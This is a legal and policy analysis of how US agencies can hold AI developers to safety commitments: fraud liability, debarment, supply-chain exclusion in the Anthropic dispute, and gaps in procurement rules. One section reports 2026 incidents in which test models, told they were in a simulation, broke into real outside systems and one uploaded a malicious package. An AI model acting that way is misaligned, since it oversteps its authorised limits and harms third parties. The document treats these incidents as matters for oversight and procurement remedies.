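| Guidehouse and Nan McKay, June 2024 | It would provide a secure system for housing-aid applications | It had not met the contract's security requirements | $7.6 million and $3.7 million | Whistleblower |
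| Penn State, October 2024 | It was entitled to payment under 15 defense or NASA contracts | It had not put required controls in place | $1.25 million | Whistleblower |
| MORSECORP, March 2025 | Its security controls earned a certain score | The score was too high and controls were missing | $4.6 million | Whistleblower |
| Raytheon and Nightwing, May 2025 | Raytheon was entitled to payment under 29 defense contracts and subcontracts | It had not met their security requirements | $8.4 million | Former director of engineering |
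| Illumina, 2025 | Its products met named security standards | The products had known vulnerabilities | $9.8 million | Former executive |
| LOGZONE, June 2026 | It was entitled to payment under two Navy contracts | It scored -170 on a scale from -203 to 110 | $507,144 | Government assessors |
| Honeywell Aerospace, September 2026 | It was entitled to payment under a defense contract | One network fell short of the required standard | $2,042,518 | Former employee |
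| ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, November 2026 | They were entitled to payment under Army, Missile Defense Agency and NASA contracts | They had not met the contracts' security requirements | $13 million | Whistleblower |

These cases show what the government can collect through settlements, but not how a court would rule. Starks (2026) reports in *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government* that ILC did not admit liability and that its parent company said it had fixed the problems before settling. Hogan Lovells notes that the Justice Department rarely takes over or litigates these suits, although the department maintains that a contractor can be liable even without a breach. Parker Poe reports in *DOJ Cybersecurity Settlement Highlights Continued FCA Enforcement Risk for Government Contractors* (2026) that the department has also brought criminal cases over alleged cybersecurity misrepresentations.

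### Can whistleblowers keep suing?

Some defendants argue that the Constitution does not let private citizens enforce the law for the United States. In September 2026, the Eleventh Circuit overturned a Florida judge's ruling that whistleblowers act as federal officers without being properly appointed. Seyfarth's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of False Claims Act Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) explains that the court did not consider whistleblowers officers because they hold no continuing position. Four other appeals courts had already rejected such challenges.

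The Eleventh Circuit left the Florida judge to decide whether these suits take away executive power that belongs to the president, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA’s Qui Tam Provisions* (2026). Other challenges were pending in the Third and Fifth Circuits. Several Supreme Court justices have shown interest in the question, but the ruling will probably delay a decision from them, according to Ropes & Gray's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA's Qui Tam Provisions* (2026). If the justices ended these suits, the Justice Department could still bring its own, but employees would lose the financial reward for coming forward.

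The government can already stop a whistleblower's suit it dislikes. In November 2026, Willett (2026) upheld the dismissal of *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*, a case about the scientific integrity of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trials. Brook Jackson, who had worked for a company that ran trial sites, brought the suit. The government declined to take part but later stepped in to end the case, arguing that the claims were weak, conflicted with public-health policy and would be a burden to litigate. An administration that wanted agencies to adopt AI quickly could give similar reasons for ending a suit about a developer's safety tests.

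### Four statements a developer might make

If a developer falsely certified that it gave CAISI access to a model, the government could prove this from CAISI's records, which should show which model the testers received and when. The developer would struggle to claim ignorance, because its staff would have arranged any access. If access was an eligibility condition, the agency could also argue that it would not have awarded the contract without it.

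A developer might still mislead the agency with a statement that is literally true. For example, it might give CAISI a model without the web-browsing tools that customers get, then sell the agency a version that has them. A court could treat the statement "we gave CAISI access" as a half-truth under *Escobar*. The agency can avoid that argument by having the developer certify the version, the dates and the tools it provided.

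The certification "We follow our published framework" is easier to disprove when the framework is specific. If a developer's new model crosses the framework's cyberattack threshold and the developer releases it without the required extra safeguards, its test records will show that the certification was false. If the developer raises the threshold before the release, the certification is true. If the framework promises only "appropriate" safeguards, the two sides will first have to argue over whether the developer broke it.

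The developer could not avoid liability just by calling its statement a legal opinion. In *SuperValu*, the Supreme Court noted that a plumber who says their work complied with state law is also making a claim about the pipes. Similarly, a developer that says it followed its framework is making a claim about its tests and safeguards.

A developer might certify that its model weights are protected to a particular security level. If the level is a list of controls, assessors can check each one, and the cybersecurity settlements are a close precedent. But RAND's levels describe the attackers that security should stop, so a claim to meet one is partly a prediction. A successful theft would not prove that the claim was false when the developer made it, because good security sometimes fails. Contracts should therefore define the level as a set of controls. Even then, a developer might argue that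 weight security was not material to an agency that bought the model only to help write letters.

To punish a developer for fraud over the claim "Our model is safe," the government would have to establish what "safe" means, show that the model fell short and prove that the developer knew it. One harmful answer would not be enough, since testers can probably find a way past most models' safeguards. The developer could also argue that the claim was its honest opinion.

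The government would have a better case if the developer had called the model safe without disclosing that its own tests found the model gave workable instructions for a weapon. Proving that omission would be much easier than proving that the model was unsafe. An agency should ask for a narrower statement than "the model is safe", for example that the model refused all 200 requests in a named test and that the developer has disclosed every test the model failed.

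### What a lie would cost

Suppose the developer of the $20 million assistant lies about CAISI access, and the reseller sends 12 invoices. The table uses the statute's penalties before adjustment for inflation.

| Scenario | Government's loss | Triple damages | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant is worthless to the agency without the testing | $20 million | $60 million | $60,000–$120,000 |
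| The agency would have paid $18 million for an untested assistant | $2 million | $6 million | $60,000–$120,000 |
| The contract costs $1, with one invoice, and the assistant is worthless | $1 | $3 | $5,000–$10,000 |

If the assistant has been drafting letters well, the $6 million outcome is more realistic than the $60 million one. Hogan Lovells also finds, based on recent cybersecurity settlements, that the Justice Department does not expect to recover everything the government paid. If the developer had reported the lie promptly and cooperated, the court could reduce the damages from $60 million to $40 million, or from $6 million to $4 million.

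The one-dollar contract matters because some developers have sold AI to agencies for almost nothing. Triple damages on such a contract would be close to zero, and the penalty, even adjusted for inflation, would be trivial for a large developer. Whistleblowers would also have little financial reason to come forward. An 18% share for the whistleblower would be worth about $1.1 million in the $6 million case, but only $900 to $1,800 on the one-dollar contract, which would not cover a lawyer's fees.

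The government's losses can exceed the contract price. If attackers exploited a weakness that CAISI would have found, the contracting agency might claim the cost of cleaning up, but it would have to persuade a court that the false certification caused the loss. It would be simpler for low-priced contracts to include a fixed payment for false certification, set at a reasonable estimate of the harm.

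### Vague duties, continued payment and weaker promises

*SuperValu* only partly answers an objection contractors may raise, that nobody can commit fraud by breaching a vague duty. A company that knew what the agency meant can't use unclear wording as a defence, but the government must still prove that the company's statement was false. GSA's clause, for example, requires "reasonable efforts" to have a model prioritise accuracy. A developer that made a serious effort and believed it was reasonable faces little risk of liability. Agencies can make such duties easier to enforce by explaining in writing what they expect.

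Another objection is that an agency may keep paying after it learns of a breach, because its staff need the assistant every day. Under *Escobar*, the developer could then argue that the breach was immaterial. Mondaq's *An Escobar Roundup* reports that many courts have rejected cases on this ground, though a minority have let them continue. The outcome can depend on where the case is heard. *With Actual Knowledge Comes Lack of Materiality* (Goddard, 2021) favours the Fifth Circuit's strict approach over the broader one in the Ninth Circuit, which includes California.

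An agency that learns of a breach can protect its position by objecting in writing, setting a deadline for repairs and withholding part of the payment. Under *Escobar*, paying in full despite knowing of the breach is strong evidence that the breach was not material. Payments made before the agency learned of it would help the developer much less.

Liability could also make developers promise less. A lawyer who expects a safety framework to become evidence in a fraud case will want to replace "we will" with "we aim to". This is a bigger problem for voluntary promises than for terms the agency writes, because a bidder can't weaken a mandatory requirement and still qualify.

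Honest mistakes are not fraud, and companies that report problems can get more lenient treatment. The Department of Justice's *Cooperating Federal Contractor Resolves Liability for Alleged False Claims* credits Verizon's cooperation in a 2023 settlement of about $4.1 million over incomplete security controls. Agencies could further reduce the legal risk by requiring a developer to certify only specific facts it can check, such as test dates and security controls, not its broader safety goals.

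## Can an agency shut out a developer over safety lapses?

An agency can stop buying from a developer it considers unsafe, usually without proving any wrongdoing. Barring the developer from all federal business is much harder, because officials have to show a continuing risk. A company that has fixed the problem has a good defence.

### From ending a contract to excluding a supplier

Most of the rules for the milder tools come from the FAR and ordinary contract law. Supply-chain exclusion rests on two statutes: section 3252 of Title 10, which covers defense systems, and section 4713 of Title 41, which covers every executive agency. After the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, two courts interpreted these statutes, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) and the D.C. Circuit in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department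 of War* (2026).

| Tool | Who decides | What the official must find | Company's chance to respond | How long it lasts | Who can review it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending a contract for convenience, or not renewing it | Contracting officer | Stopping serves the government's interest; no fault needed | None required | That contract | Contract appeals board or Court of Federal Claims, mostly over payment or bad faith |
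| Termination for cause | Contracting officer | The contractor broke the contract | Usually notice and time to fix the problem | That contract, plus a mark on the company's record | Contract appeals board or Court of Federal Claims |
| Finding that a bidder is not responsible | Contracting officer | The bidder has not shown that it is able and fit to perform | No formal hearing | One award | GAO or Court of Federal Claims, through a bid protest |
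| Suspension | Agency's suspending and debarring official | Adequate evidence of misconduct and an immediate need to act | Usually 30 days, after the suspension starts | Normally up to 12 months, longer if legal proceedings begin | Federal district court |
| Debarment | Agency's suspending and debarring official | A serious cause, shown to be more likely than not | Usually 30 days after the proposal, with a hearing if key facts are in dispute | Generally up to three years | Federal district court |
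| Exclusion under section 3252 | Secretary of defense | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a system, and milder measures are not reasonably available | The statute allows action without notice, but the Constitution may require it | No fixed end | Federal district court |
| Exclusion under section 4713 | Head of the agency | Any person may sabotage or manipulate a product, and milder measures are not reasonably available | Before the decision, unless an urgent security need justifies delay | No fixed end | D.C. Circuit only, within 60 days |

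If the agency with the $20 million assistant loses confidence in the model after the reseller has done a quarter of the work, it can end the contract for convenience, but it will owe about $5 million for that work plus the reseller's reasonable costs of stopping. Terminating for cause would cost less, but the agency can do so only if the reseller has broken a term, and a safety lapse alone doesn't breach a contract that has no safety terms. Letting the contract expire is simplest, since no contractor has a right to have an option renewed.

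A contracting officer can easily find a bidder not responsible, because the bidder has to show that it is fit. But the finding affects only one award, and in the assistant's case the officer would be judging the reseller, not the developer. Officers also can't blacklist a company by repeatedly rejecting it on the same ground. In 1980, a federal appeals court held that the Air Force had violated a dairy supplier's rights by rejecting it for lack of integrity without letting it answer the charge.

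Suspension and debarment apply across the government. Even a proposal to debar stops new awards, although existing contracts normally continue. An official can act on a fraud conviction, a serious breach of a federal contract, or any other cause serious enough to cast doubt on a company's current fitness to do business with the government. A developer that lied about its safety tests could therefore face debarment as well as a fraud claim.

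A debarred developer's model might still reach an agency through a reseller. The California court cites the rule that a contractor may not give a debarred company a subcontract worth more than $45,000 without a compelling reason. The rule exempts commercially available off-the-shelf items. If the model behind the assistant counted as one, this rule would not stop the reseller from supplying it. A supply-chain exclusion can cover subcontracts as well.

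### Why large companies rarely stay excluded

The FAR allows debarment only to protect the government, not to punish. The official therefore asks whether the company is trustworthy now, and must consider whether it reported the problem promptly, cooperated, disciplined those responsible and improved its controls. A company can often avoid exclusion, or end it early, by signing an administrative agreement that commits it to reforms under outside supervision.

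The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) shut BP out of new federal contracts after a safety failure. In 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and caused a huge oil spill. The EPA suspended BP in November 2012, shortly after the company agreed to plead guilty to criminal charges. BP sued, then settled in March 2014 by signing a five-year agreement on safety, ethics and corporate governance, with an independent auditor to check its progress. Within a week, it was bidding for drilling leases in the Gulf of Mexico again.

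Agencies rarely exclude companies this large. They debarred more than 1,000 people and companies in most years of the 2010s, but most were individuals or small firms. In 2002, the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, found that agencies had suspended or debarred only one of 43 top contractors, for five days, although four of the ten largest had at least two criminal convictions. Large companies can afford the reforms and lawyers that persuade an official to let them back in, and agencies often need what they sell.

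### What the Anthropic rulings say about exclusion

Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk under both statutes. The Yale Journal on Regulation notes that the department could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels. Challenges under each statute go to a different court, so two courts examined much the same conduct, and they disagreed.

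In the California case, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252, which covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. In Lin's view, Congress was concerned with covert acts such as planting malicious code, not with a supplier that openly insists on a contract term. The department had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The department tested each model before deploying it, and Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model afterwards.

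A month later, a D.C. Circuit panel voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under section 4713, which refers to what "any person" may do and so covers more than adversaries. Judge Gregory Katsas pointed out that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. He concluded that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to block work the department considered authorised (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

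The courts also differed on procedure. Lin held that, without a real emergency, the government had to give Anthropic notice and a chance to reply before acting. She rejected Hegseth's bare statement that milder measures were unavailable, because nothing showed that the department had considered any. The D.C. Circuit was satisfied that the department had notified Anthropic promptly and then let it contest the decision. The department reconsidered and kept the designation, according to MLex's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*.

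Lin and the D.C. Circuit also disagreed about the department's motive. Lin found retaliation, based partly on an email that a senior Pentagon official sent Anthropic the day after the designation became final, saying the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The D.C. Circuit held that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation.

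Hegseth had also ordered defense contractors to stop all commercial activity with Anthropic, and the government conceded that no statute allowed this. An agency can use these laws to exclude a product from its own supply chain, but not to organise a general boycott of the developer. Lin accepted that the department could lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic and choose another AI supplier.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to do so, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing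 En Banc*, objects that the panel relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words point to a different set of threats. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal the California decision. While the litigation continues, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems under section 4713.

If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, agencies will have a strong power to exclude developers, but it will be poorly suited to safety lapses. The panel's reasoning depends on the possibility that a company might deliberately make its product refuse, which is a choice a careless developer has not made. The power may therefore be easier to use against a developer with strict safeguards than against one with weak ones. CCIA, a technology trade association, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the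 Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

### The order to end contracts in Memorandum 11

*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, orders national security agencies to end contracts only where a company has "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its AI policies. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year but must report them to the White House within 30 days. The order would not normally cover a civilian agency buying an AI assistant for its caseworkers.

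Commentators mostly connect the instruction to the Anthropic dispute. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes it as aimed at companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology. One of the policies supports this reading by directing agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval.

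But the same policy requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when needed. An official could argue that a developer whose models repeatedly escape their test environments fails that standard. One accident would not be a "pattern", though, and the policy concerns systems the agencies have adopted, so it does not clearly cover failures in a developer's own laboratory.

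The memorandum could also discourage developers from keeping the power to withdraw a dangerous model. Withdrawal may be the quickest response when a developer discovers the danger, but keeping that power in a national security contract may violate the policy. The contract could instead require the developer to warn the agency in specified circumstances and let the agency decide whether to switch the model off.

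An agency can follow the instruction most easily by ending a contract for convenience, which requires no breach. It can terminate for default only if the company has broken a contract term. Agencies may soon have more such terms to enforce, since Crowell & Moring expects them to turn the policies into contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026). If an agency treated a company's public criticism as a "pattern of conduct", it would face the retaliation argument that Anthropic won in California.

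### Would the 2026 break-ins justify exclusion?

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to its report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their environment was real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests.

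These incidents would be enough for an agency to end a contract for convenience or choose another supplier. They would rarely support termination for cause, because the tests were not part of the agency's purchase and most contracts don't cover how a developer isolates its experiments.

The incidents are relevant to whether a company is responsible. Connecting an attack test to the internet by mistake is a failure of operational controls, and a contracting officer could ask the company to explain the cause, describe its repairs and prove that they work. Without satisfactory answers, the officer would have reasonable grounds to reject the company's bid to supply a model for cyber operations, but much weaker grounds to reject its bid to supply a letter-writing assistant with no access to outside systems.

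Debarment would be hard to justify on these facts. None of the developers set out to attack anyone, and the misconfiguration suggests negligence more than dishonesty. An official could still use the catch-all cause if a company hid an incident, or if the same failure recurred after the company claimed to have fixed it. If a company finds four break-ins in a single review of old tests, they suggest one flaw, but a new break-in after the first discovery suggests that managers didn't act on what they had found.

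Supply-chain exclusion fits least well. The malicious package comes closest, since planting bad code in a public repository is a common way to attack software supply chains. But both statutes concern what a person or adversary may do to a product the government uses, and here the model acted against its developer's wishes. An accident that the company itself publishes is also unlike the covert sabotage Lin described.

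Prompt disclosure should count heavily in a developer's favour. The debarment rules already treat it as a mitigating factor, and punishing it would discourage other companies from reporting. The credit should depend on how soon the developer told the victims and the government, how complete its account was, and whether it came forward before a reporter or outside tester found the problem. Disclosure should not protect a company that keeps making the same mistake.

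### When the agency needs the developer

Excluding every developer with a serious incident could leave agencies with almost nobody to buy from. The Pentagon signed its large 2025 AI agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI's models also broke into another company's network in July 2026, so a ban on developers with such incidents would leave only xAI of these four. The remaining developer might not be the safest, because a company that investigates or reports less will appear to have a cleaner record.

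An agency's threat to shut out a developer is also less believable when the agency depends on that developer. The National Security Agency was using Claude Mythos when Trump signed Memorandum 11, and Breaking Defense reported that the memorandum's waiver would allow the agency to continue. Shortly before declaring Anthropic a risk, Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude. Lin considered that threat inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. An agency may have trouble persuading a judge that a developer is too dangerous to buy from if it is also asking for more of the developer's product.

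An administrative agreement like BP's would usually be a better remedy than excluding a frontier developer. After a break-in, the debarring official could write to ask the company why it should remain eligible. The developer might then agree to have an outside engineer confirm that each cyber test is cut off from the internet, to report any escape within 72 hours, and to accept suspension if it breaks the agreement. Agencies could keep buying the developer's models, and the improved test environment would also protect people who have never used them.

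The threat of suspension will still be weak if the agency can't manage without the product. For the $20 million assistant, the agency could require the reseller to keep a second developer's model tested and ready, and to practise switching to it once a year. This would add to the price, but the agency could stop using an unsafe model without interrupting its caseworkers' work.

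## Which purchases would fall outside the conditions?

A safety condition in the FAR would not cover some of the government's most important AI deals. The FAR does not govern other transaction agreements or free trials, and it requires no written clauses for purchases of up to $15,000. When an agency buys a model that the public can also buy, the FAR applies but favours the seller's usual terms unless a statute, an executive order or an agency's own rule overrides them.

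### The preference for commercial terms

The Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994 made it easier for agencies to buy ordinary commercial products and services. It directed agencies to prefer such products and, as far as practicable, to use only contract clauses that implement a law or executive order or match standard commercial practice.

The act also generally exempts commercial purchases from procurement laws passed since October 1994, unless a law carries civil or criminal penalties or expressly overrides the exemption. The FAR Council can still apply a law to these purchases if it finds in writing that an exemption would not serve the government's interests. Defense purchases have a similar rule. A bill on AI safety that did not mention commercial products might therefore not cover most of the models agencies buy.

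A model on sale to the public almost certainly counts as a commercial product or service. The legal definition also covers products with minor changes for government use, so a developer's "government edition" would usually qualify. It also covers new versions that will reach the market in time for delivery, which could include a model due for release next month.

The rewritten Part 12 strengthens the preference. Koses (2026) reports in *Supplement to the FAR Class Deviations* that the rewrite dropped 46 clauses and provisions, about 30% of those that had applied to commercial contracts. Under the *FAR Overhaul* text, agencies also rely on the seller to do all the pre-delivery testing needed to show that a commercial service meets the contract's requirements. A seller might cite that rule to oppose a clause providing for government testing before delivery.

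### Who writes the clause

If the contracting officer for the $20 million assistant drafts a clause that gives CAISI access to each new version of the model, the officer needs an approved deviation to use it, because the clause is not on Part 12's list for commercial contracts.

If the FAR Council added the clause to the list on its own initiative, the agency could still waive it. The contracting officer would have to find the clause inconsistent with customary commercial practice, and the head of the contracting office would have to agree. The agency's senior procurement executive could approve a waiver for a whole class of purchases. Part 12 does not allow such waivers for a clause that implements a statute or executive order. An agency can also require a clause through its own FAR supplement, and its officers then need no deviation.

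An executive order can quickly add a clause to commercial contracts. Part 12's list already includes clauses based on executive orders, even on subjects that have little to do with the product, such as texting while driving. Less than five weeks after Executive Order 14398, on diversity programmes, GSA started putting the resulting clause into new commercial contracts. Koses told officers that if a contractor refused to add it to an existing contract, they should consider whether the contract still met the agency's needs or should end. An order on AI safety could add a clause in the same way, within the limits of the president's authority.

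Customary practice can also change. Three states have passed laws requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks, so a seller would struggle to argue that publishing one is contrary to customary practice. Giving government testers access to models is harder to describe as customary. Five developers give CAISI access, but under separate voluntary agreements, and a business that buys a chatbot doesn't normally get a promise that government testers will have access to the next version.

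Making safety an evaluation factor would avoid much of this difficulty. Under Part 12, agencies are to tailor the evaluation terms to each purchase, so an agency could give credit for safety as part of technical quality without adding a clause. The agency would still have to write the winner's promises into the contract, because otherwise the winner could stop keeping them after award.

### How GSA overrode sellers' terms

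GSA's AI clause shows that an agency can depart from the commercial default. Schedule contracts typically incorporated the seller's own licence before GSA adopted the clause, as the law firm Wiley explained in *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*. The clause now overrides any conflicting terms of service, including those a user accepts by clicking a button.

In the June draft, GSA placed the clause in the part of the contract that takes precedence when two documents conflict. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement objected that a reseller could become liable for duties that the developer refused to accept. It wanted GSA to limit that precedence to terms on the security, integrity and confidentiality of government data, and to protect contractors when a developer would not change its standard terms.

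Unlike most contracting officers, GSA writes its own supplement to the FAR, and it negotiates for many agencies at once, so a developer that rejects its terms risks losing a large market.

Agencies also acquire AI by switching on features in software they already license. Tillipman cites Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini as examples in Washington Technology. The original agreement governs the new feature, and an agency that wants different terms for the AI may have to renegotiate the whole agreement. GSA's clause covers such features, but an existing contract keeps its old terms until someone amends it. A condition that applied only to new contracts could therefore miss a frontier model that reached thousands of staff through a software update.

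### Models for less than a dollar

In August 2025, OpenAI offered ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 a year under OneGov, GSA's programme for negotiating technology deals across government, according to Government Executive's *OpenAI to give federal agencies ChatGPT access at $1 per year* (2025). GSA lists similar offers from other developers, with Google's Gemini at $0.47 per agency until February 2027, and xAI's Grok at $0.42 and Perplexity's product at $0.25 until March 2027.

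Two of the largest suppliers have since started charging for use. OpenAI gives agencies 50% off tokens, the small units of text that a model processes, until December 2028. Anthropic gives 40% off until January 2029, with no minimum purchase. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) describes agencies as dealing with dependence on promotional prices, which would make it harder for them to stop buying from a developer that rejected a safety term.

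GSA's clause can cover near-free deals when an agency orders through a schedule contract, because the clause has no minimum price. But these deals would weaken any condition that depends on contract value, such as the $100 million threshold in Section 1634 of the Senate defense bill. A developer could supply every office in the Defense Department for $1 each and remain far below that threshold.

Usage pricing makes contract value a better measure of how much an agency relies on a model. But the analyst firm Gartner, which Wilkinson cites, warns that token costs are hard to predict. An agency might therefore sign a contract without knowing whether its spending would pass the threshold. The number of users or the sensitivity of the work would be a better trigger for the conditions.

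### Card purchases and free trials

A purchase of up to $15,000 is normally a micro-purchase, which staff can often make with a government payment card. Fifty chatbot subscriptions at $25 a month cost $15,000 a year. The *FAR Overhaul* text requires no written clauses for a micro-purchase, and this exemption overrides any other FAR requirement. An agency may add a clause anyway, but someone paying by card on a developer's website has little chance to negotiate one.

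Some security bans, such as those on Huawei equipment and TikTok, still apply to purchases of this size. The government could therefore cover small AI purchases by banning certain models, such as those CAISI has not examined. A performance clause, such as a duty to report incidents, would not apply to them by default. Agencies are also not allowed to split a large purchase to get under a threshold, so the agency couldn't buy its $20 million assistant through 1,334 card payments.

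A completely free trial falls outside the FAR, which governs purchases made with appropriated money, so it runs on whatever terms the agency and the developer accept. OMB's rules on how agencies use AI still apply, but their exemption for limited pilots may cover the trial. A developer could get an untested model into an agency's daily work before any purchasing condition applied, and staff who came to rely on it would press the agency to buy it.

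### Other transaction agreements

Most acquisition rules apply only to procurement contracts, so they do not cover "other transactions," which are agreements that are legally neither procurement contracts nor grants. A civilian agency can use one only if Congress has authorized it to.

The Defense Department's main authority for prototypes is section 4022 of Title 10. It requires at least one of the following:

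- A nontraditional defense contractor or a nonprofit research institution plays a significant part.
- All the significant participants outside the government are small businesses or nontraditional contractors.
- Parties outside the federal government pay at least a third of the cost.
- A senior official finds that exceptional circumstances justify the agreement.

A "nontraditional" company is, broadly, one that has not recently done defense work under the government's full cost-accounting rules. Commercial contracts are generally exempt from those rules, so a developer that sells the department only commercial products can remain nontraditional however large it becomes.

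The department used other transactions for its 2025 agreements with four frontier developers, according to Washington Technology. A FAR clause on safety testing would not have applied to any of them, though the department could have negotiated the same term.

The department may award a follow-on deal for large-scale production without a new competition if it chose the prototype's participants competitively and they completed the project successfully. The follow-on can be an ordinary contract, which would include the FAR's clauses, or a second "other transaction", which would not. If the prototype agreement lacked a testing condition, the department would have to negotiate one for production with a single supplier whose product its staff already used.

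Other transactions are still subject to some oversight. Senior officials must approve the largest agreements in writing, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) can examine the records of many agreements above $5 million, and the False Claims Act covers false claims for payment. GAO does not generally hear protests about who won, but it will consider whether an agency was entitled to use an other transaction. In 2018, it upheld Oracle's protest against an Army cloud deal with REAN Cloud because the prototype agreement had not provided for follow-on production and REAN had not finished the whole prototype project.

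A statute can cover other transactions if Congress drafts it broadly enough. Section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 defense act, on AI security, covers companies that have an "agreement" with the Defense Department, but it would not apply to other transactions if the secretary implemented it only by amending the acquisition rules. A separate instruction to the officials who negotiate these transactions could cover them. Similarly, GSA used a separate letter to apply Executive Order 14398 to leases and other agreements outside the FAR.

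The table shows how far each kind of condition would reach.

| Route | Condition in the FAR | Agency clause | Statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial purchase under Part 12 | Yes, if Part 12 lists it, but the agency may waive it unless it implements a statute or executive order | Yes, through the agency's supplement or a deviation | Yes, if it overrides the commercial exemption or carries penalties |
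| Order from GSA's schedule, including near-free deals | Yes, through GSA's main contract | GSA's clause applies; the ordering agency can add little | Same as above, unless a price threshold excludes the deal |
| AI feature added to an existing licence | Only after someone amends the contract | Only after someone amends the contract | Depends on whether it covers existing contracts |
| Purchase of up to $15,000 | Bans can apply; clauses are optional | Optional | Yes, if it covers purchases of any size |
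| Free trial | No | No, though the agency can restrict what staff use | Yes, if it covers use as well as purchase |
| Other transaction | No | Only if the parties negotiate it | Yes, if it covers these agreements |

### What agencies gain from these routes

Tillipman calls commercial purchasing the most common route for federal AI but does not give its share of spending. The 2025 defense agreements had a combined ceiling of $800 million, but this does not show how much was paid. A GSA official told FedScoop that the limited-time AI offers had saved the government $1.4 billion. Shares of spending cannot be calculated from these figures, and spending would be a poor measure anyway, since a whole department's use of a model may appear in the accounts as a payment of less than a dollar.

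Supporters of the faster routes want agencies to get new technology while it is still new. Kevin Rhodes, the head of federal procurement policy, said in OMB (2026) that acquisition should be judged by faster delivery, stronger competition and better value, not by how well people handle paperwork. An agency that spends a year negotiating for a product that changes every few weeks may end up with an old model and weaker safeguards. Lighter rules also attract companies that would otherwise avoid federal work. Even after GSA softened its clause, the Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, warned that parts of it could hamper technology companies' sales to the government (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah'*).

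Tillipman summarises *Buying Blind*, her article on corruption risk and weakened oversight, in Washington Technology. She writes that agencies buy AI through routes that "systematically limit" their ability to negotiate protections, including transparency, audit rights, control over their data and safeguards against dependence on one supplier. She considers this a more serious failure than the one that drew public attention in the Anthropic dispute, in which a company tried to restrict the government.

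GSA's clause partly addresses her criticism by giving agencies a right to test models they buy on commercial terms, but GSA took seven months to produce it. Her argument applies less well to other transactions. Under these agreements, the department can demand almost any safety term, so if one is missing, either its negotiators did not ask for it or the developer refused.

The president or Congress could avoid many of these gaps by regulating which models agencies may use, whatever the type of agreement. A rule against using frontier models that CAISI has not examined would cover the 47-cent deal, the free trial and the military prototype. It would need an exception for the government's own testers, who have to run a model to examine it.

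## How often are restrictions on contractors waived or weakened?

Officials appear to grant few formal waivers of security and AI restrictions, although nobody publishes a complete count. More often they postpone a restriction, exempt whole categories from it or change what it covers. In January 2026, the White House withdrew a requirement that software suppliers complete a security form.

Suppose a rule lets agencies buy only AI models that government testers have examined. Officials could weaken it in four ways. An individual waiver would let the agency with the $20 million assistant buy an unexamined model. A general exception might exempt every tool that only drafts letters. A delayed deadline would let all agencies buy unexamined models for another year. If officials replaced the government's tests with self-attestation, a developer would only have to state that it had tested the model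 itself. The Defense Department made this kind of change when it suspended CMMC's outside assessments. Conditions can also be scaled back before they take effect, as happened to GSA's AI clause between drafts and to the testing period in Executive Order 14409, which fell from 90 days to 30.

### The ban on Huawei equipment

Since August 2019, Section 889 of the fiscal 2019 defense act has barred agencies from buying certain telecommunications equipment from Huawei, ZTE and three other named Chinese companies. Since August 2020, it has also barred them from contracting with a company that uses such equipment as an important part of its systems, even if the company uses it only for work unrelated to the government. This second ban resembles a company-wide AI safety condition because it governs how a contractor runs its own business.

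An agency head could waive the second part once for a particular company, but only until August 2022. Under the interim rule in the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2020), the company had to give a compelling reason for needing more time, list the banned equipment it had found, and plan how to phase it out. The agency had to consult the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and give it 15 days' notice, then tell Congress within 30 days of granting the waiver. In an emergency, the agency could skip the consultation and report afterwards.

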